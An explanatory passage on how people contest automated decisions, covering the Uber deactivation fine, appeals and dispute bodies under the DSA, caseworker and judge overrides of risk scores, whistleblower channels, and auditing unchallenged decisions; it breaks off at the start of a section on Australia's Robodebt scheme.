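Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software in Europe suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of a group of drivers that eventually grew to 171. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

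In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found that these deactivations were automated decisions because no human had taken part in them, and that they seriously affected drivers, who could no longer earn money through the app. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how the system worked. PPC Land reports that Uber has since stopped the practice.

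Uber has appealed. It maintains that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could dispute its actions, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes the fraud suspensions, so it doesn't show how many people the system affected. The courts may have to determine whether Uber automated permanent deactivations. They may also reduce the fine, since companies have overturned or are still contesting close to 40% of the value of all GDPR fines, according to an analysis that PPC Land cites.

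The case is a success for collective complaint, because 171 drivers working through an established organisation could get much further than one driver writing to customer support. But six years passed between the complaint and the fine, and a driver who loses his income needs an answer within days. The fine also does not compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain information about the decisions, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

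### How the rights differ, and how they may change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, but the EU had not amended it by mid-November 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would turn it into a set of conditions under which institutions may make automated decisions. According to PPC Land, an institution could then leave a decision to software even if a human was available to make it.

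An early compromise text among the member states dropped this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. But the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Parliament and the member states must still agree on a final text, so Article 22 could still change.

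The UK has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that the Act lets organisations justify automated decisions by their own legitimate interests, which EU law doesn't permit. They must still inform people and offer a way to contest the decision, including human review. The UK also keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use health data. A person in the EU can argue that the institution should never have left her case to software, but in the UK she will more often have to accept that it was allowed to and argue about the result instead.

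California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027 for businesses that already use automated technology in significant decisions, such as those about housing, jobs and loans. They apply to technology that wholly or substantially replaces human decision-making. They would cover a private landlord but not a city council, because the underlying privacy law applies to businesses. The Legal 500 notes that a business is exempt from some opt-out duties if it offers a proper human appeal. The reviewer must understand the system's output, consider other relevant information and have authority to change the decision, a more precise definition than the GDPR's.

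Colorado's SB 26-189, due on the same day, reaches further in one respect because it covers technology that "materially" influences an important decision, so a company can't escape it by having an employee make the final choice. Within 30 days of a bad outcome, the company must describe the technology's role in plain language. People can correct inaccurate data and ask for meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company with thousands of applicants might argue that reviewing each case would cost too much.

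Colorado may be unable to enforce the law when it takes effect. In April 2026 the US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against the state's earlier AI law, and on 27 April the court approved an agreed order that also covers the law replacing it. The attorney general can't investigate or prosecute any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to suspend the law. The plaintiffs can make that request until 28 days after Colorado completes its regulations, and the state had scheduled a public hearing on the regulations for late October. The order doesn't invalidate the law, so companies still have to prepare for it.

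### Appeals inside the platforms

Online platforms must publish the outcomes of their appeals, so they are the best-measured example of these procedures. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to give the user its reasons. The user can then complain to the platform for free. The platform must have qualified staff supervise these complaints rather than leave them entirely to software, and it must send the user its decision with reasons.

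Users challenged 165 million decisions in this way in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, affecting almost 50 million posts, accounts and other items, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA appeals*, an unofficial tally of the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, gives a reversal rate of 39.1% among platforms that disclosed outcomes. Google Search recorded 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

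These figures show that appeals often succeed. They are weak evidence about decisions that nobody challenged, because users choose what to appeal. Platforms also review their own decisions and report the results, so a low rate of successful appeals could mean that they make few mistakes or don't often admit them.

### Taking a platform to an outside body

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. They can challenge a removal, a suspension, or a platform's refusal to act on something they reported. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. By September 2026 there were eleven of these bodies.

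Some of the bodies report much higher rates. User Rights, based in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025 (Eder, Russo and colleagues, *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, 2026). Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice. Missing evidence accounts for much of that rate. In cases where User Rights expected a platform to send the restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without the information it needed, and nearly all of those went in the user's favour. When it could carry out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time.

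The Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, had a similar problem. It decided over 7,000 cases for the user by default because it couldn't review the content. In the roughly 3,000 cases where it could, it sided with the user 59% of the time. That rate is more informative than the default decisions, which show only that the platform didn't send the post. Default decisions do at least prevent a platform from winning by withholding evidence.

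Users with suspended accounts have the most trouble getting a review. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, by the Appeals Centre's chief executive (Hughes, 2026), reports that the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. More than 5,000 eligible disputes were about suspended accounts. By the end of that period, the Centre had examined the relevant content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, because platforms were usually unable or unwilling to supply it. These users may also have the most at stake, since they can lose their income or years of photographs.

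The Act requires platforms to engage with the dispute bodies in good faith, but not to follow their decisions. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that legislators chose this because experts feared binding decisions would in effect privatise the courts. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled content in line with User Rights' conclusions in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%. Those rates include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform's original decision. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms.

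Hughes argues that decisions matter even when platforms ignore them, because together they reveal recurring faults. Three organisations brought the Appeals Centre more than 1,000 disputes about potentially harmful posts that platforms had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platforms on 68% of the posts it reviewed, and it sent case studies from these disputes to the board of national regulators that oversees the DSA. That may improve moderation later, but most of the posts are still online.

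A simpler step sometimes resolves the dispute first. User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform before ruling, and the platform can reverse its decision. Such reversals ended 35.8% of its completed cases, although the share ranged from around 2% on one platform to more than half on another. Showing the complainant's account to someone who has to respond seems to be enough in many cases, though platforms may also give way because they expect to lose.

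### Who should pay

The bodies charge users nothing, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues think this was a mistake. The idea behind Article 21 draws on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which participants played a game that imitated content moderation. Moderators made more accurate decisions when users could appeal to an outside body. But in the game the body's decision was binding, and users paid a substantial fee that was refunded only if they won. Users therefore had a reason to bring strong complaints, and moderators, who might have to pay, had a reason to avoid mistakes.

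The DSA dropped the binding decisions and made the fee optional and nominal. Users can choose among the bodies, so any body that charges will lose cases to those that don't. The Appeals Centre announced a €5 fee but never collected it, and Hungary abolished a fee of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system now rewards the number of complaints more than their quality.

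Sullivan and colleagues write from an industry partnership that convenes the platforms paying for these disputes. The dispute bodies have the opposite interest, because cases bring them income. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, but that doesn't clearly show that free access attracts weak complaints. About half of the rejections concerned disputes outside Article 21's scope, which people may have filed through confusion about the rules or through carelessness. Even a small fee might also deter people with little money, which was part of Hungary's reason for abolishing its own. Sullivan and colleagues themselves call for empirical study. Fiala and Husovec's results can't show that the present system improves moderation, because that system lacks two conditions of their experiment.

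In the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, external researchers identified five problem areas: fees, which decisions users can take to the bodies, how platforms share case information, whether platforms tell users that the bodies exist, and whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions. The researchers found that the system is operational and still developing, and that its effectiveness depends on clearer law and good-faith cooperation. The study doesn't assess whether any large platform has broken the law, so it doesn't establish whether Meta's low rate amounts to bad faith.

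### Rules the reviewer takes as given

In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms and conditions, according to the Commission. A user who appeals therefore usually has to argue that her post didn't break the platform's rule. If it did, a careful and independent reviewer will normally uphold the removal, even if the rule is a bad one.

The families with grandparents would have the same experience under the GDPR. The city could promptly tell them that software had scored them and explain that the household rule leaves grandparents out. A senior officer with full authority to correct the score could read their letter, find the score correct and give them clear reasons. A court could confirm that the city had followed its policy, as the judge did in the Southwark case. The families would still need two flats, even though every step had worked.

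Some challenges contest the rule itself. A court can strike down a policy that discriminates unlawfully, and the DSA requires platforms to consider users' fundamental rights when they apply their terms. The Uber decision went against the company's method of deactivating drivers, regardless of whether each deactivation was justified. But these challenges test whether a rule is lawful, not whether it reflects what residents value.

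There is a good reason for this limit. Waldron's argument for majority decisions is as much an objection to an officer rewriting the household rule as to a tribunal doing so, and another officer might decide the next case differently. But individual appeals give people no way to dispute the rule itself with those entitled to change it.

In *Speech Contestation by Design* (2023), Niva Elkin-Koren and Maayan Perel make a similar criticism of platform appeals. They argue that moderation software shapes what counts as acceptable speech across a whole platform, and that winning back one post hardly changes this. They want platforms to build disagreement into the system. Elkin-Koren had proposed one way to do so in *Contesting Algorithms* (2020). A rival model, designed to represent public interests such as the lawful reuse of copyrighted work, would check material that the platform's software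 was about to remove. When the two conflicted, an independent decision would settle the case and help correct the platform's software. This would protect people who never appeal. But somebody would have to choose which interests the rival model represents, and its designers could overlook the same minorities as the platform.

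## Staff who override the system or report it

A housing officer can act before an applicant loses the flat, whereas an appeal comes afterwards. The officer can override the system, using her authority to depart from its output for one household. Or she can report that the system itself is wrong, which is slower and riskier for her but could help every household.

### How an override works

In August 2016 the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its staff a risk score. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a worker handling a report of possible abuse or neglect sees the caller's account, hundreds of items of administrative data about the family, and a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the predicted chance that a child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again, but the worker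 doesn't see how the software calculated it.

She then decides whether to send an investigator, and she can override most scores on her own judgement. If the score for predicted risk of foster care reaches 18, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and she needs her supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. She needs no approval to investigate a family with a low score.

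An office also has to decide when staff must write down their reasons. If the invented city's officers must give a reason only when they depart from the ranking, agreeing is quicker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Somebody then has to read the reasons together, because a manager who reads one note about a man who avoids hospitals learns only about that man. A team that maintains the model could read thirty such notes and learn that hospital visits are a poor measure of harm.

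Officers can't depart from the ranking every time they disagree with it, because flats are scarce and managers notice. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as a limited budget. Suppose an officer may depart from the ranking once in the next two allocations. Half the time the ranking already picks the household she would choose. The rest of the time, a departure would do an amount of good that averages 10 on some scale. If she saves her override for the second allocation, it is worth

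$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5,$$

so she should use it on the first only if it would do at least 5 units of good there. With more allocations ahead, the best strategy depends on how unequal the cases are. If a few matter enormously, she should wait for them, and if they are much alike, she should spend her overrides early. Doubling the benefit of every override changes nothing, because it doubles the value of waiting too.

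Pokharel and colleagues compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often when places had just opened up, on Mondays, and early in the financial year. The researchers reconstructed that pattern as a rule from past decisions, so the caseworkers weren't necessarily overriding an automated score. Staffing or intake schedules could also explain the timing. Still, a family's chance of an exception may depend on when its file arrives.

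The model also assumes that the official rule favours the most vulnerable household, while the officer favours the one that would benefit most. An officer who overrides for that reason disagrees with the council's goal rather than correcting a mistake in the software.

### How review becomes a rubber stamp

People who work with software tend to rely too much on its output and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer may overlook a family in danger because its score is low, or act on a high score even though the file contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026)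 cites work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring a system were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations, where they could have done the most good.

Automation bias isn't inevitable, though. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the tasks and earned more by finishing quickly. The four that found no bias all tested experts on the kind of work they normally do. Three of the nine also tested such experts, and they found much less bias. This suggests that people review carefully when they have the knowledge and a reason to. Employers influence both, and they can easily give staff reasons not to review carefully.

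Lack of time and fear of blame both discourage staff from overriding the system. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not others. In marginal cases, recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges changed their decisions even when the underlying risk predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant later does something terrible. A housing officer has the same incentive, because she can share the blame for a bad decision with the software only if she followed it.

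Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards, while misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

An employer can also set an explicit target for agreement. The health news outlet STAT reported that NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, aimed to keep patients' nursing-home stays within 1% of the days its algorithm projected, and that employees who missed this target risked losing their jobs. The companies had said the algorithm was only a guide. Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. STAT (2026) reports that a court has ordered the company to hand over documents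 showing how NaviHealth trained and assessed staff on the algorithm. If those documents confirm the target, staff had little freedom to depart from the projections.

An office can reduce over-reliance on a score by having the officer record her own judgement before she sees it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this worked, although participants preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require it. A council that chose software based on staff preferences might therefore choose the version that makes staff less careful. Officers also need enough time to form a judgement, because an officer with three minutes per file will enter whatever lets her move on.

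### Who answers for the decision

When review is a formality, the people who designed the process can avoid explaining it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call one way of doing this agency laundering. Someone responsible for a matter gives another person or process a part in it, and presents that process as neutral or reliable. This hides her own part, so she fails to account for it. They give the example of a university department head who wants to abolish a subject. He appoints a committee that he knows will abolish it, then tells objectors that the committee decided.

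Delegating a decision doesn't always launder agency. If a head of department appoints a committee because he believes in shared government, he has to explain only his choice to delegate, even if he can predict the vote. A council doesn't launder its agency just by using software. It would if councillors who wanted to house fewer newcomers gave heavy weight to years of residence, then told rejected applicants that an impartial algorithm had ranked them.

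Staff can also be blamed for an automated system's failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447 to argue that a human operator may take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. A housing officer is in this position if she has to approve scores she can't examine. If a violent partner injures a woman whom the software ranked too low, the council can point to the officer's signature. The power to override protects applicants only if the officer has the time and information to use it, and otherwise it mainly makes her easier to blame.

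### What happened in Allegheny County

Soon after Allegheny introduced its score, a software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. Creating such errors for an experiment would have been unethical. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 reports made between January 2015 and December 2017. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and families with an investigation already open.

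Staff hadn't ignored the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they began using it, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports that the correct score would have labelled mandatory.

The workers didn't follow the screen blindly. They investigated 66% of all the cases it labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest. The difference in services matters because even the correct score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker was right.

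De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well partly because they could still look up the original records and had learned the job before the score existed. Workers hired later might not do as well.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny County's staff with those the tool would have made alone. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the corrected data in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper.

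| Measure | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated by the tool alone: Black / white children | 71.0% / 51.0% | 67.9% / 50.0% |
| Investigated by staff using the tool: Black / white children | 61.8% / 52.8% | 50.2% / 43.1% |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main finding held up on the corrected data. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 percentage points between Black and white children, and staff reduced it to 7.1. But the gap was 7.8 points before the county had the tool, so staff mostly kept the tool from widening an existing disparity. The result on accuracy reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can tell from the data whether the tool or the staff were more accurate. They add that accuracy here means predicting the tool's own targets, which aren't what the workers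 were trying to predict.

### When departures help and when they harm

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a random set of families (N = 4,681 in the whole trial), the teams could consult a score that predicted removal into foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

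Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both. The teams seem to have become better at choosing which children an investigation would help, and they didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes mentioned changes over time more often, and may also have mentioned other family members more often. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

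The law didn't allow Grimon and Mills to test the algorithm alone, so they estimated its results by assuming it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions in its favour. Outcomes under the teams were slightly better than the estimate for the algorithm, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Grimon and Mills also estimated that the algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it. The trial is therefore good evidence that staff benefit from a score they can ignore, but weaker evidence that they do better than the algorithm alone.

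The main evidence that overrides can make decisions worse comes from judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a US city between 2016 and 2020. Judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and most made overrides no better than random. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

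The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They paid more attention to relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. They also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had committed a serious violent crime while on bail.

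Overrides can bring back the inconsistency and prejudice that software was supposed to remove. In an experiment by the European Commission's research service, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that they followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system gave it. When they ignored it, they followed their own discriminatory preferences, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable (EU Policy Lab, 2024). Human review therefore didn't filter out the discriminatory advice, and it made the fair system less effective. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clearer guidance on when to override and giving decision-makers data on their own record. Albright also found that judges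 followed lenient recommendations unevenly, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial knew that the score used only a family's history, and they also had the caller's account of what was happening now. The better judges also used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. A housing council could therefore accept an override only when the officer names a relevant fact that the score leaves out. "He is too frightened of hospitals to go" would qualify, but "she seems a deserving case" would not. The council should also compare overrides across officers and groups of applicants, because a prejudiced officer can learn to write acceptable reasons.

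### Reporting that the system itself is wrong

Allegheny's workers compensated for bad scores one family at a time, but that didn't fix the database queries. An officer who thinks the software is faulty needs to reach someone who can change it and has to reply.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a formal procedure for differing professional opinions. Under Management Directive 10.159, as revised in 2015, an employee first tries to settle the matter with her supervisor. If that fails, she files a written opinion that sets out the agency's position, how hers differs, and what could happen if the agency is wrong. A programme manager screens out submissions that don't belong in this procedure, such as personnel grievances. A senior manager then appoints a panel to review the opinion, and the dissenter can propose names for one seat.

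She and the panel agree on a written statement of her concerns, so that the panel can't answer an easier question than the one she asked. The panel investigates and reports to the senior manager, who decides and gives reasons. She can appeal to a higher official and ask the agency to publish the file. The directive forbids retaliation.

Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand the shaking. The panel disagreed, and the agency's executive director rejected his appeal in 2014. His employer had to answer his argument in writing, but the procedure's weakness is that the agency still judges its own position.

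The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for employees who disagree with foreign policy. A diplomat sends a message to the department's Policy Planning Staff, who circulate it to senior officials and are supposed to send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The diplomat can't take the dissent to a panel or appeal the reply. The messages are meant to stay inside the department, so people can write frankly, but the department can also ignore them without embarrassment.

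The channel hasn't always protected people from hostility either. In 2017 about 1,000 employees signed a dissent message against President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go.

A panel of experts suits a dispute about evidence, such as whether hospital visits are a poor measure of harm. An officer who objects to the household rule instead needs a guaranteed reply from the councillors who can change it, which is closer to what the Dissent Channel is meant to provide.

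Staff who have no such channel, or have stopped trusting it, may organise. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 well-documented challenges to AI systems. Unions, professional associations and groups of employees often objected before a system had harmed anyone. Protests by Google employees, for instance, led the company to end its work on Project Maven, a US military contract. Institutions' responses included denying responsibility, restricting people's ability to object, and making small concessions to buy time. The study can't show how often staff succeed, because its cases came largely from press coverage and incident databases.

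### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may also go to a regulator. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers who report breaches of certain EU laws, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. Employers with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and respond within three months. Workers can instead go straight to an outside authority. If an employer punishes someone who has made a report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason.

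Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened a confidential tool for such reports. Before December 2027, an officer who reports that a high-risk housing system lacks proper human oversight may not be reporting a breach, because the oversight duty won't yet apply.

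California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects a much narrower group. It covers developers of the most powerful AI models, and its main protections apply to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. SB 53 does not protect a city housing officer, but California's older labour code does if she reasonably believes she is reporting a violation of the law.

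None of these laws helps an officer who thinks a lawful rule is unjust. Whistleblower protection usually covers only reports of illegality or danger, so an institution that wants to hear about bad rules has to invite those objections itself.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewers were not told why an application had scored highly. They therefore had little basis for disagreeing with the software. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of nationality discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

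The authority caused the worst harm by how it treated people after selecting them. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid a small part of the cost themselves, it often reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Its anti-fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of families because they suspected the families' childcare agency. In 2014 one team did this to about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven.

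Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the authority, reviewed that case and concluded in a March 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her managers didn't follow her advice. The government began to compensate those families only after an outside committee recommended it in late 2019, and the public didn't learn of the memo until October 2020. A parliamentary committee then questioned Palmen, and in December 2020 it published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee also criticised parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom had fallen deep into debt.

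Palmen's memo was about how the authority treated families after suspecting them, so acting on it wouldn't have removed nationality from the risk model. But it identified a serious wrong more than two years before the government began to put it right. A procedure like the NRC's would have required a senior manager to answer her in writing and allowed her to appeal. That might not have been enough, because ministers wanted a hard line on fraud and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. Officials in Australia also went ahead with the Robodebt scheme after government lawyers had doubted that it was legal. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the Dutch parents.

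## From many objections to a changed system

A successful appeal obliges an institution to change only one result, so it can correct hundreds of decisions and keep the system that produced them. Palmen's memo led nowhere for years because nobody had to act on it. Before separate objections can change a system, someone has to record them together, group them by cause, check the decisions that nobody challenged, and compare the results with a threshold chosen in advance. Someone also needs the power to suspend the system or rewrite the rule.

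### From complaints to causes

In the invented city, complaints might reach reviewing officers, the front desk, councillors and the courts. If each keeps separate files, ten complaints from parents of babies will look unrelated. A common record would show what each applicant said was wrong, what the reviewer found, and which part of the system was responsible. It should include cases that the city settled, or the city could keep its worst mistakes out of the count by settling them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) similarly advises Australia's federal agencies to give senior officials a quarterly report on tribunal cases, including settlements, withdrawals and the overturn rate.

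The cause of an error affects how much evidence the city needs. An objection from one mother of twins is enough to prove that the code leaves out babies, since it treats every baby the same way, and the city should rescore households with babies at once. An objection from one man who avoids hospitals is much weaker evidence of a fault, because every model scores some people wrongly. The city has to find out whether the model does this unusually often to people like him.

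The city has to group the rejected complaints too, or it will overlook the families with grandparents, whose scores are correct under the household rule.

### What appeals leave out

Suppose the city makes 10,000 decisions in a year. Applicants appeal 200 of them and reviewers overturn 104. The overturn rate is 52%, the same rate that outside bodies reported for disputes with Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But the appeals uncover errors in only 104 of the 10,000 decisions, or 1.04%, and are weak evidence about the other 9,800. None of those are wrong if applicants noticed and challenged every mistake, but about 5,100 are wrong if the appealed decisions were typical.

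To find out, the city draws 400 of the unchallenged decisions at random and asks reviewers to decide them afresh, without seeing the original results. They conclude that 40 were wrong, which is 10%. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.03,$$

or about 7% to 13%. (If the city repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.) The best estimate is that 980 unchallenged decisions were wrong, and the interval runs from roughly 690 to 1,270. On the best estimate, appeals had uncovered fewer than one error in ten.

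The estimate is only as accurate as the reviewers' judgments. If the reviewers see the same file as the software, they will miss whatever the file leaves out, so they should also contact some of the households.

People who don't appeal may be the worst affected. Some Australians who received debt letters under the Robodebt scheme couldn't respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A woman who shares a phone with a violent partner may be in more danger than anyone else on the housing list and less able to appeal. Auditors should therefore count mistakes and record how much harm each one did.

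A random sample can also miss errors that affect a small group. If families with grandparents account for 2% of decisions, a sample of 400 will contain about eight of them. Even if the software were wrong about 30% of such families, there would be a 6% chance that all eight files were correct. The city can reduce this risk by sampling extra files from groups it is worried about, then weighting the results so that the extra files don't distort the overall error rate.

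### When the rule itself is out of date

Auditors who compare decisions with the written rule can find only departures from that rule. Even if most residents now think illness should matter more than long residence, the software could pass the audit with no errors. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which people can contest a system's outputs but have no say over the categories behind them.

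To find out whether residents' values have changed, the city has to ask them about the rule. It could show a random group anonymised files, without the scores, and ask which household should get the next flat. If their choices consistently differed from the ranking, the council would have a reason to reconsider the rule.

A council might get a different account of what residents value from a survey than from a discussion panel. Mushkani's *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes a project in Montréal in which residents rated photographs of streets alone, then discussed them in small groups and gave a joint rating. The joint ratings weren't simply averages of the individual ones, because discussion led people to notice different things and sometimes to reinterpret the criteria. Only 12 people took part in the groups, so the project can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

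### Who can stop the system, and when

The council should choose its threshold before it sees the results, because officials who dislike a figure can usually find a reason to tolerate it. It might decide to suspend the software if the lower end of the interval is above 5%, as it would be with an interval of 7% to 13%. Using the lower end protects the council from suspending a good system because of an unlucky sample. Where mistakes could endanger people, it might use the upper end and accept some false alarms.

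Mushkani proposes other triggers for cities that use AI in planning public spaces. They include a cluster of complaints that indicates systematic harm, use of the system beyond its approved purpose, and drift in its data. A standing panel of residents could recommend a pause or a return to an earlier version, and a council committee would approve any change in the system's purpose. The proposal is untested and sets no numerical thresholds, so officials could argue about whether a few complaints amount to a cluster.

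Different bodies should probably have the power to suspend a system and the power to rewrite its rule. Waldron's argument implies that elected councillors should decide what counts as a household. But they meet only occasionally and may be reluctant to admit a mistake, so a smaller independent body could have the power to suspend the software until the councillors act. Its order would be temporary and could cover only the affected households. The city would need another way to allocate flats in the meantime.

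### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when people win their appeals but nobody has to act on the pattern in those appeals. Welfare payments depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The Department of Human Services divided each person's annual income evenly across the year and treated the result as their fortnightly earnings.

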